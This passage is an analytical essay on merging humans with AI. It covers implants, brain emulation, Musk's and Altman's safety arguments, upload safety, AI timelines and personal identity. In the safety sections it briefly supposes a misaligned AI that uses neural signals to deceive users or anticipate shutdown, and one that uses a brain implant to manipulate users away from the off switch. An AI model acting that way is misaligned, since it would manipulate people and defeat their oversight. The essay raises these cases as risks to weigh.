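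Reading from the brain tolerates much more error than writing to it. A decoder can work well with a small sample of neurons because many of them carry overlapping information about the same movement, the language model corrects some of the errors, and the user can see a wrong word and try again. Someone with a false memory would have no such way to catch the mistake. So we can't use steady progress in decoding to predict when Schneider's "Human Calculator" chip might be possible.

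Decoders that read brain activity work only on movements and words that the user attempts or deliberately imagines, and they must first be trained on that user. They can't search a person's memories or pick up an opinion the person has never put into words. Silverman emphasises that Neuralink's implant does not cure paralysis or restore sensation or natural speech.

### Merge Labs and other routes without electrodes

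Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, wants to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue. It has raised about $250 million, and its long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" to increase human ability, agency and experience, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI, which Altman runs, invested in the company's first funding round and will collaborate with it on AI models for science.

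Merge Labs plans to use molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry information in and out. Ultrasound passes through soft tissue far more easily than light does, and could reach many more cells than a few threads can. But neurons do not naturally give off ultrasound. One existing method uses it to detect changes in blood flow, which lag neural activity by a second or more and so are slow for speech. A molecule that altered how a neuron reflects sound could give a more direct signal, and another that made the neuron respond to sound could let a device send signals to it. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder, has spent years engineering gas-filled proteins that show up on ultrasound.

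Doctors would have to deliver new genes to the brain's own cells for them to make such proteins, and a healthy customer might find that as alarming as surgery. OpenAI expects AI to help by interpreting intent from "limited and noisy signals". Its announcement includes no performance measurements, so Merge Labs is for now a well-funded research programme.

In September 2026 Kurzweil joined a start-up that hopes to connect brains and computers with nanoparticles, an approach closer to his own forecasts. Such particles might convert a magnetic field or light from outside the head into a small electrical effect beside a neuron, or do the reverse. They are much simpler than the microscopic robots he predicts for the 2030s, but they face some of the same problems: getting enough of them to the right places, telling one neuron's signal from another's, and making sure they do no harm over decades.

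### The steps of uploading

Uploading would require far more information than any of these interfaces collects. The most thorough recent survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. A company could sell a chatbot trained on your diary long before anybody could make an emulation of you. The chatbot might imitate your style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

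The first step is to preserve the brain. Technicians pump in chemicals that bind its proteins together and stop decay. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a pig brain that researchers had treated this way and then stored at very low temperature. Its synapses, the junctions between neurons, were still visible under an electron microscope, which shows that fine structure can survive storage. Nectome, the start-up where Altman left a deposit, grew out of this work. Nobody has yet read a specific memory out of a preserved brain, so it remains uncertain whether the method keeps everything that matters. The chemicals also rule out reviving the original tissue.

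The next step is to scan the brain by cutting it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photographing each one with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the pictures and traces every neuron through them to reconstruct the full wiring diagram, called a connectome. People have to check the tracing, because a single mistake can join two neurons that never touched or cut one in half.

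A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how readily each neuron fires. To build a model, researchers have to add equations for the neurons and synapses and find values for the parameters. Ideally, these values would come from recordings of the same brain while it was alive, so the work should start before preservation. Finally, researchers run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body so that it can receive sensory input and act.

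### From worms to people

Zanichelli and colleagues compare progress in five species:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half the neurons | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye and swimming responses |
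| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models of some circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small local samples | Human-sized networks without a person's wiring |

The fruit fly is the most impressive case. In 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu, a co-author of the survey, published a model of almost the whole fly brain. It takes the connections from the map and treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would take part in feeding, so the wiring alone evidently explains a good deal. But the units all follow the same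 basic rule, and the model doesn't learn, get hungry or age. Researchers can use it to study particular circuits, but it doesn't reproduce a fly's whole mental life.

The worm shows that a map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to emulate it. Although the worm has only 302 neurons and scientists published its connectome in 1986, the best models still reproduce only certain behaviours. The connectome leaves out much of what the neurons do, including the chemical signals that spread between cells outside the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of all the species on ten dimensions, and none did well on all ten. They add that the field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful.

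Recording is an even bigger obstacle. No method has captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The zebrafish figure comes from tracking calcium while the animal's head is held still, a technique that is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. Researchers can spend years scanning a dead brain, but to record a living one they must reach billions of active cells without damaging them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then applying those rules to large brains. If the rules found in flies don't hold in people, even a perfect scan of a human brain would not be enough to simulate it.

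Scanning a whole human brain is still a long way off. Researchers who imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104 of them. Storing images of a whole brain would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods reduce such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave more than 15 million terabytes.

Costs have fallen quickly, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and costs around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The true costs today would probably be higher, since mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. Even if the price per neuron fell a thousandfold, the first human brain would cost more than $8 billion.

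Computing power is a smaller problem than people often assume. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. A human brain would therefore need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025. Large AI companies own many more than that, although moving signals between the chips fast enough would be hard. Researchers have already run networks nearly the size of a human brain on such machines. Those networks used simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person's wiring, so they were not uploads.

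These estimates could be badly wrong if a faithful emulation needs more detail. Some researchers think neurons and synapses will be enough, while others suspect that an emulation must also include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or even individual molecules. According to the survey, experiments should settle this, first in worms, fish and flies. The survey's estimate is that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains, so a large investment, or AI that can do much of the research, might speed up progress considerably.

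## Would merging make AI safer?

Altman hoped that merging would prevent a conflict between humans and AI. Musk hopes merging would let AI learn what people want. Other supporters want the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human, who would have human values from the start. Each argument has a gap, and all of them depend on the technology arriving before superintelligence.

### Would a merge prevent a conflict?

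Written out in steps, Altman's 2017 argument is:

1. If two species want something that only one of them can have, they will come into conflict.
2. Humans and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species.
3. So humans and superhuman AI will come into conflict.
4. Members of a team who care about each other's well-being avoid such conflicts.
5. Merging would put humans and AI on a team of this kind.
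6. So merging would prevent the conflict.

The second step is doubtful, because an AI need not want to dominate anyone, but Altman's argument could work without it. Musk, as quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, pointed out that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into small corners of the world. Gorillas never competed with us for dominance, and few people have wished them harm, but they lived where people wanted timber and farmland. Nearly any large project needs energy, materials and space, so an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might treat us similarly. Altman came close to this point when he wrote that an AI might find the differences between us and bonobos barely worth discussing.

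The fifth step is much weaker. Wiring a gorilla's brain to a logger's would not have saved the forest. It would have helped if the logger had cared about gorillas, but that didn't require a wire. An AI that cares about everyone's well-being is already aligned, so Altman's argument works only if someone has already solved the alignment problem, which merging was supposed to help solve.

Becoming one species with AI would not be enough either. Humans are already one species, and they have fought one another throughout history. If Americans merged with American AI and the Chinese with Chinese AI, the two groups could still go to war. Some AI systems would also not be merged with anyone. People worry most about a system that escapes its developer's control, and such a system would be just as dangerous even if millions of people had merged with other systems.

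Strad, a newcomer to AI safety who wrote a sympathetic essay about the merge, suggests that making an AI part of us would tie its objectives to ours more strongly than programming could. Strad is less sure that being connected to a superintelligence would let us control it.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, Musk describes how such a tie might work. He divides the mind into a primitive limbic system, which drives the desire for food and sex, and a much smarter cortex, which handles thinking and planning but mostly works to satisfy the limbic system. He says phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. A friendly AI might join that layer, with humans as its "source of will".

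The anatomy is crude, but the brain may well be an example of a clever system serving a simpler one. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same bodies, and an animal whose cortex ignored hunger and danger would have died. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, which is trained by a company and could keep running after its user died. Engineers would have to train the AI to serve the person, which again is alignment.

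### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk's main safety argument is about the speed of communication. In the same interview he complained that an AI could communicate at terabits per second while a person manages only a few bits, so that for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree". If you wanted to make a tree happy, you would have trouble finding out how. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. An AI can carry out people's will only if it knows what they want.
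2. It learns this from what they communicate.
3. People communicate extremely slowly.
4. Implants could make them a thousand or even a million times faster.
5. So implants would let AI know much better what people want.
6. So AI would be more likely to do what people want.

Musk said this idea "may help" but that he wouldn't call it a panacea. That claim is more modest than some of his other remarks about Neuralink, but it still depends on the fourth step being true.

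In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Researchers measure a person's rate by working out how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

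An expert typist produces about 120 words per minute, or two per second. English words average about five characters, counting roughly, and each character carries only about one bit, because readers can usually guess what comes next. That gives

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

People also take in information slowly when they need to move very little, which counts against a supporter of implants who blames the typist's fingers. Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that would test this explanation, and one of the best is blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which a competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold, and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards managed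 about 18 bits per second.

Some results are further from 10. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits per second and recognise objects at 30 to 50. But Musk hopes for at least a thousandfold improvement, so a factor of five makes little difference.

### A day's output

Suppose that someone is awake for sixteen hours and produces 10 bits in every second of them. The day's total is

16 × 3,600 × 10 = 576,000 bits

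There are eight bits in a byte, so this is 72,000 bytes, or 72 kilobytes. Most photographs taken on a phone are much larger.

Now give this person a faster connection. Information can't leave a channel faster than it enters, so the rate at which it arrives is

R = min(S, C)

where S is the speed of the source, here the person, and C is the capacity of the channel. If an injury has reduced C to 2 bits per second, a better implant could make communication five times faster. Once C reaches 10, further improvements to the implant do nothing. The benchmark in which Paradromics (2026) measured over 200 bits per second shows that the hardware has already passed this point. At 200 bits per second, the device could transmit the whole day's output in 48 minutes. Musk said that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years. That connection would need about six tenths of a second, and would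 then have nothing to send until the next day.

At 50 bits per second, the day's total would be 360 kilobytes, and the megabit connection would need about three seconds.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that our slow mouths and fingers hold back our thoughts. We could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if we could think them all at once, but we think them one at a time. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a direct connection to a computer, because they predict that his brain would communicate through that connection at about 10 bits per second.

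People rarely reach even this limit. Musk estimated that the average person communicates less than one bit per second over a whole day. He counted each token, a short piece of text that language models process, as if it were one bit, but his estimate is about right. At one bit per character, someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 80,000 bits over the day's 86,400 seconds. So most of us could tell AI several times as much as we tell everyone now, without surgery, by talking to it all day.

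Seventy-two kilobytes a day may also be enough to tell an AI what we want. A typist working for sixteen hours would write about 115,000 words, the length of a long novel, and someone who wrote that much every day about what they wanted would leave little out. As in the game Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one thing from a million. Language models have also been trained on a large part of what humanity has written, much of which is about what people want. If an AI hasn't learned what people want from all that text, letting people send it information faster is unlikely to help.

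Musk himself mentioned that slow communication has a benefit, because someone who can say only a few things has to work out what matters most. He expected faster communication to make people "far more verbose".

### Could brain signals reveal more than behaviour?

The best reply to this arithmetic is that an implant could pick up information that never reaches behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a person's whole behaviour does. An implant that got clear recordings from a thousand neurons might therefore collect 10,000 bits per second, though some of it would be duplicated. An AI could use these signals to notice things the person hasn't told it, as we do when we look at a friend's face.

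Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, compares such an implant to a side-channel probe, a device that gets information out of a system by an unofficial route. It might detect that someone is about to reach for something, is paying attention to a particular object, is tired, or has noticed a mistake. It might even identify a word before the person says it. These signals could help with alignment. If an AI booked the wrong flight and the implant detected that the user had noticed the mistake, the AI could learn from it without waiting for a complaint.

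Jiang doubts that this speeds up communication, because a signal in the brain is not yet something the person means. A word may be one of several the speaker is considering, and people prepare actions they then cancel. The person therefore has to confirm which signals the system should act on, and does so at the usual speed. Better predictions would reduce the number of confirmations, so Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later.

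I think Jiang's objection works against faster expression but not entirely against faster learning. A doctor can notice that a patient is in pain without the patient's permission. But an AI could learn the wrong thing. When a man on a diet walks past a bakery, his brain may register a strong desire for cake even though he has decided, after long thought, not to eat any. An AI that goes by the strength of the signal will order the cake. The man's decision shows in what he does, so on this point his behaviour is a better guide than his neural signals, even though it is slower.

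Social media feeds already have a version of this problem because they learn from clicks, and a feed that learned from its users' brain activity would probably hold their attention even better.

People who make implants have other reasons for wanting more electrodes. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle says an implant may have to record from many neurons to find one slow decision, just as a speed camera must take a detailed photograph to read a number plate that holds very little data. Angle also calculates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second, and says a paralysed person may want to feel in control of all that movement rather than tell a robot what to do.

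Both points are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support Musk's safety argument, because the position of your knees tells an AI almost nothing about how you want it to treat humanity. Angle, whose company sells high-capacity implants and has a commercial interest in defending them, accepts that our slow minds seem to undermine the idea of transcending our bodies through a faster connection. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that researchers would get a vastly higher rate if they counted the unconscious signals that keep us standing, but he found the argument for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

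That may be slightly too strong. Every measurement so far comes from people using ordinary bodies to do tasks someone else chose, and Jiang allows that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings. But nobody has found one, and the people inspecting Rubik's cubes should have been able to use it.

### What a faster link would leave unsolved

Even if Musk is right that implants would give AI far more information about us, the last step of his argument fails. An AI could know what people want without wanting to give it to them, just as a con artist may understand his victim perfectly. The information would help an AI that is trying to serve us but keeps misunderstanding, but an AI with other aims could use it to deceive us or predict when we are about to turn it off.

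A connection that writes to the brain adds a more direct danger. People can check AI today partly because they can disbelieve it, ignore it or shut it down. Musk called Neuralink "a generalized input-output device" and thought it could eventually cause smells, emotions and "pretty much anything" by triggering the right neurons. If so, a misaligned AI with access to the device could cause them too. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence*, an online essay in favour of merging for safety, calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem. In the film *Spider-Man 2*, the AI in the scientist's mechanical arms takes control of him.

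Manipulating someone through their brain might be easier than the film makes it look. An AI could make the person feel calm whenever they agreed with it and uneasy whenever they reached for the off switch. It wouldn't need to write a whole false belief into their brain, which no device can do. Deep brain stimulation has already made some patients with Parkinson's disease impulsive or elated as a side effect.

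An implant that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger, and it should satisfy Musk, since he said the output rate mattered most. The AI could still manipulate its user with words on a screen, as it can manipulate anyone. But Ball and others who want people to keep up with AI need information to flow into the brain as well, and a connection that can do more for its user would also let an attacker do more.

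Implants may not let people keep up with AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that they are unlikely to make anyone superintelligent. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists health risks among his reasons. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and a healthy person has little reason to risk either. Another reason is that we already have excellent ways of exchanging information with computers. According to Zheng and Meister, the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second, and the brain has a large visual system to interpret that information. You can search the internet with your eyes and fingers, and an implanted search engine would not help you understand the results any faster.

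Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out an implant that did some of the thinking itself. Such an implant would escape the limits of the biological brain, but the brain would still be the slow part of the combination. Suppose two companies use equally good AI, and one requires its AI to consult a human partner before each decision. A person takes about a second to give a quick answer, and Musk reckons a computer could execute a trillion instructions in that time. If the partner's answers rarely improve the decisions, the company without this requirement will win most of the business, and its competitor will be tempted to drop it.

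In chess, teams of a person and a computer could once beat the best computers, but the programs have become so strong that a human partner now adds very little. Zheng and Meister expect the same to happen on the roads. They say we built today's roads for drivers who process 10 bits per second, and once machines do all the driving, we can rebuild the roads for machines. People will then have to stay off them.

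People are much better suited to setting an AI's goals than to taking part in its every decision, because goals don't have to change every second. Musk could reply that this is the human partner's role, but people can do it at 10 bits per second, without a faster connection. Anyone who tried to take part in every decision would hold the AI up even with a faster connection. The bandwidth argument works only if there is a job that people can do only with an implant and that AI can't do better alone, and Musk hasn't named one.

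### Uploads as the first superintelligence

Uploading promises to avoid the slow human partner by making the human fast. The argument for it as a safety strategy runs:

1. Nobody knows how to make sure that a designed superintelligence has human values.
2. An upload of a person would have that person's values.
3. Engineers could make uploads superintelligent without changing those values.
4. So a superintelligence made from an upload would have human values.
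5. So it would be safer to build that kind first.

*Biological superintelligence* claims that this solves the alignment problem "by avoiding" it, as long as the uploads come first. It also counts implants, genetically engineered brains and coarse brain simulations as possible routes.

This strategy requires only that the upload act on the same values as the original. The upload doesn't have to be the same person, as it would for someone who hopes to live forever, and perhaps it doesn't even have to be conscious. If your neighbour died during the procedure and the upload then behaved exactly as she would have, everyone else would be as safe as if she had survived.

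Uploads might not be very safe, however. Human values include those of tyrants, and people who behave well among equals sometimes behave badly when nobody can stop them. An upload that thought a thousand times faster than its critics could have more power than any dictator has had. We would at least know what to worry about, because we have thousands of years of experience with ambitious people and far less with AI.

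Uploading a good person might not preserve their character. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom accepts that a sufficiently accurate upload could keep all of someone's beliefs, desires and personality. But he expects engineers to reach a cruder stage first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". Such a mind might do valuable work but lack the original person's sympathy or self-control. Even before the research produces a crude upload, Bostrom expects it to be useful for building neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person. If he is right, a race to develop uploads for the sake of safety could help produce unsafe minds.

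The third step worries me most, because an exact copy of a human mind is not a superintelligence and would have to be changed to become one. *Biological superintelligence* suggests adding neurons, but nobody knows what that would do to a person's values. Even a small brain injury sometimes changes an adult beyond recognition. And if an upload runs a thousand times faster than a brain, it will live through a thousand years for each of ours, so its values could change even if nobody modifies it.

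Uploads would also be easy to copy and edit. A company could make a hundred copies of its best engineer, alter each one slightly, keep whichever worked hardest, and start again from that one. Suppose that each round has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the engineer's values intact. After 100 rounds, the chance that they are still intact is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This could happen without the company intending it, simply because it preferred copies that never asked for a holiday. An upload that cared about its family would be at a disadvantage. The 99 per cent figure is invented. Careful developers might do better, but they would be competing with careless ones.

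A more cautious version of the strategy would leave the uploads unenhanced. Governments could upload several people they trusted, run the uploads at moderate speed, forbid any editing, and have them work on aligning designed AI. This avoids most of the drift, and I find it the most convincing proposal for merging as a safety measure. However, it would need strict international control over who could run an upload. It would also need a working upload, and nobody has yet managed to produce one, even of a worm.

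### The timing problem

Even a merge that worked perfectly would protect nobody if it came too late. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

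The forecast had changed a great deal since the summer. Less than three months earlier, the most confident member of the group had given only even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent. They then extended the recent trends in several ways, and most gave arrival dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

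Other forecasters have also changed their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

The forecasts for merging are much later, even though most of them come from people who want it to happen:

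| Development | Expected date | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Patel |
| Implant that carries a megabit per second | Perhaps 2029 | Musk, in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth interfaces | Perhaps by 2035 | Altman, in 2025 |
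| People as "some sort of futuristic cyborg" | 2034 to 2039 | Musk, in 2024 |
| Merger of humans and computers | About 2045 | Kurzweil |

Musk's dates are probably too early. In August 2024 he hoped Neuralink would have ten patients by the end of the year, but it had three in early 2025. He also said the company should consider healthy customers only after thousands of people had used the implant for years with minimal risk. So far only a few dozen people have one. There is no widely accepted date for uploading, and no one can yet record all the activity of a mammal's brain.

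The AI forecasts may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs sharply, mainly because of one piece of evidence, and may have to change it again. But even if superintelligence took until 2035, five years longer than Patel expects, merging could arrive in time only if everything went roughly as Musk and Altman hope and most people accepted the surgery within a few years of its becoming available.

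Defenders of merging can answer that AI will speed up neurotechnology as well. *Biological superintelligence* proposes using AI that is not yet at human level to develop implants and uploads before anyone builds the dangerous kind. This is reasonable, since AI already traces neurons and decodes speech. But some parts of the work can't go much faster. If AI made research ten times faster, twenty years of it would take two, but finding out whether an implant is safe after five years would still take five. AI research has fewer delays of this kind because most of its experiments run on computers. And an AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a couple of years might itself be the dangerous kind that merging was meant to prepare people for.

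Slowing AI down would be simpler. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can do all their research. Bostrom writes in The Conversation that enhancing humans before building superintelligence is perhaps the most attractive route. His example is genetic engineering, though, and children with improved genes would need two decades to grow up. A pause of twenty or thirty years would also give implants time to develop, and people with better minds might make fewer mistakes with AI when the pause ended.

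But a long pause would help everyone working on safety. Alignment researchers could use the time from the first day, while surgeons were still waiting for trial results. A government deciding how to spend those years would need a reason to think that joining people to AI was more likely to work than changing the AI itself, and neither Altman nor Musk has given one.

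## Would the person who merges still be the same person?

Anyone who merges with AI to live longer, or to keep up with it, expects to survive the merger. The usual reason for expecting this is patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information or computation and survives wherever that pattern continues.

Kurzweil is a patternist because the matter in his body keeps changing. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, quotes him as writing that most of our cells turn over within weeks and that even neurons, which last much longer, exchange all their molecules within a month. The claim about neurons is too strong, since they keep their DNA for life, but they do replace most of their proteins. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even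 though the water changes every millisecond.

Patternism also fits the idea that the mind is a program running on the brain. Schneider says a patternist would include in this program the senses, the areas that combine what the senses detect, attention, memory and general reasoning. The patternist concludes that if a computer could run the same program, you could live in the computer. Schneider thinks this conclusion would be wrong even if the upload were perfect and fully conscious.

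### The man left in the scanner

Her main example is Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005). Its hero, Jake Sullivan, has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment. A company offers to scan his brain and load the pattern into an android modelled on his body. The android will take over his name and property, while the original Jake lives out his remaining days in comfort on the moon. Jake lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when a doctor tells him he can come out, he is still in his original body. He says that "this me is still doomed", even though the android has escaped the disease.

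Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. In steps, it runs:

1. If patternism is true, anyone with Jake's pattern is Jake.
2. After the scan, the man in the scanner and the android both have Jake's pattern.
3. So the man is Jake, and the android is Jake.
4. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other.
5. So the man and the android are one and the same person.
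6. But they are two people, since one is about to leave for the moon and the other is not.
7. So patternism is false.

A patternist might object to the second step because the man and the android stop being exactly alike as soon as they see different things. But everyone's pattern changes a little from one second to the next. If such small changes ended a person, nobody would survive for more than a moment. If they don't, the man and the android both still count as Jake.

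The novel does sway the reader by following the man in the scanner. The android also remembers lying there full of hope, and from its point of view the procedure worked. So Jake's disappointment doesn't prove that the android isn't him. The argument is instead that numerical identity allows only one of them to be Jake, and that their patterns give no reason to prefer either.

Schneider (2008) argues in *Future Minds* that a duplicate of you would be someone else even if the original were destroyed. Schneider imagines an astronaut who is due to travel by a machine that scans and destroys the body on Earth and builds a duplicate on a distant planet. If the machine failed to destroy the original, the astronaut would still be on Earth, so the person on the planet would be someone else. Schneider argues that the same must be true when the machine works properly, because whether you are a particular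 person shouldn't depend on whether somebody else, far away, is alive or dead.

### Adding continuity in space and time

Schneider then considers whether a further condition could repair patternism, namely that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. When you go out to collect the post, you pass through every point on the way. A diagram of your life, with place on one axis and time on the other, would show an unbroken line. The line for the man in the scanner runs through 42 years on Earth, into the laboratory, out again, and off to the moon. If the android were Jake, his line would have to jump from the scanner to wherever the android woke up.

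Suppose a person survives only if the pattern continues along an unbroken path. Then there is only one Jake, as there should be. He is the man on the moon, and the android is what Schneider calls an "unwitting impostor".

The condition also rules out uploading. To exclude the android, it has to require that the brain or body itself follows an unbroken path, and destructive uploading ends both. If a patternist counted the data's path through the cable from the scanner to the computer as enough, there would again be two Jakes, because Jake's data travelled to the android in the same way. Under this condition, customers of the company in the novel would be paying for a replacement, and Schneider expects that few would sign up.

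Gradual replacement is harder to judge. Artificial neurons inside the skull would follow the same path as the brain they replaced, so the condition seems to allow them. If the processing moved by radio to a computer in another city, the person would be partly in each place for a time. *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, observes that even this modified patternism offers no principled way to distinguish uploading from other enhancements.

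The patternist's other choice is to accept that both Jakes are the same person. A million copies of *Middlemarch* are all the same novel, and perhaps a person can have many copies too. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* defends an account of this kind, using the distinction between a type, such as the novel, and its tokens, such as the individual copies. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, as a novel is, and points out that the leading theories of personal identity all treat the mind as a concrete thing.

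Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, deny that a mind could be abstract. A program, like an equation, has no location and causes nothing, whereas a mind has thoughts that can make someone get up and open a window. A patternist can correctly answer that a running program does cause things, but a running program is a token, a single instance on a particular machine. If you are a token, the survival of the type doesn't save you when that token is destroyed, just as other copies of a book don't save the one that was ruined.

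### Six accounts and their verdicts

Some philosophers keep the link between survival and the mind but handle duplicates differently. On the closest-continuer view, you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you, provided it is close enough. After the scan, the man who climbs out is closer to the old Jake than the android is, so he is Jake. If the scan had killed him, the android would have been the closest and would have been Jake. The view gives a clear answer in each case, but it makes your survival depend on outside facts, which, as Chalmers notes, some people find unacceptable. Suppose a technician loads your upload in another city and then forgets to destroy your brain. On this view the upload is not you, though the same upload, with the same thoughts, would have been you if the technician had remembered.

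Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity (2015) holds that a person can continue along two branches at once. On this view, both Jakes are continuations of the man who entered the scanner, and they become separate people as soon as they diverge, so ending either one would be a death. Jake should then have expected to wake up both in the scanner and as the android. The theory fits how both of them feel, but its defenders have to explain how two different people could each be the man who climbed in.

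In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit drew the more radical conclusion that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons dividing your brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with your memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, most of us would say that you had survived, and it would be strange if the success of the other one killed you. Yet they are two different people, so they can't both be you. Parfit's answer was that, strictly speaking, neither is you, but you still have everything worth wanting from survival because your memories, intentions and character carry on in someone.

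Other philosophers tie survival to the brain or the body. What Schneider calls brain-based materialism holds that you are the material of your brain and body, and that thought cannot transfer to anything else. Animalism, the view that you are a human organism, has trouble with a case in which surgeons destroy everything but your brain and keep it working. Your thoughts would continue, so it seems that you would survive even though the organism would not. Some animalists reply that the organism would survive in this reduced form, because the brain sustains the organism's most important functions.

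The table assumes that the implants, replacements and uploads work perfectly and are conscious.

| Account | Implant added to the brain | Gradual replacement | Destructive uploading | Copying, with the original left alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patternism | You survive if enough of your pattern remains | You survive | You survive | Both are you, which is a contradiction |
| Brain-based views | You survive if the brain remains | You die on strict versions, and survive on those that let a brain change its material | You die | You are the original |
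| Animalism | You survive | You survive if the rest of your body lives on | You die | You are the original |
| Closest-continuer view | You survive | You survive | You survive as the upload | You are the original |
| Branching identity | You survive | You survive | You survive as the upload | You continue as both, who are now separate people |
| Parfit | What matters continues, as far as your psychology does | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both, though neither is you |

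On all of these accounts, people who have a brain-computer interface today are still the same people. Noland Arbaugh, for example, still has the brain he had before his implant. The accounts differ most on destructive uploading, which is the form of merging with the least room for error because it cannot be reversed.

Copying would disappoint a dying customer even if the android counted as Jake, because the man in the scanner would still have a fatal disease.

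Two further views don't fit into the table. If each of us has a soul, whether the person survives merging depends on whether the soul goes along, and no scan could tell us that. If there is no self, as the Buddha and David Hume are often read as teaching, then nobody survives even a night's sleep, and a person might merge for other reasons, such as adding intelligence to the universe. Brenner (2024) considers several ideas of what an uploaded person could be, including a soul, a computer, a pattern and a simulated object, and finds problems with each. Brenner adds that, whatever we are now, copying someone's mental states seems unlikely to move that person into a computer.

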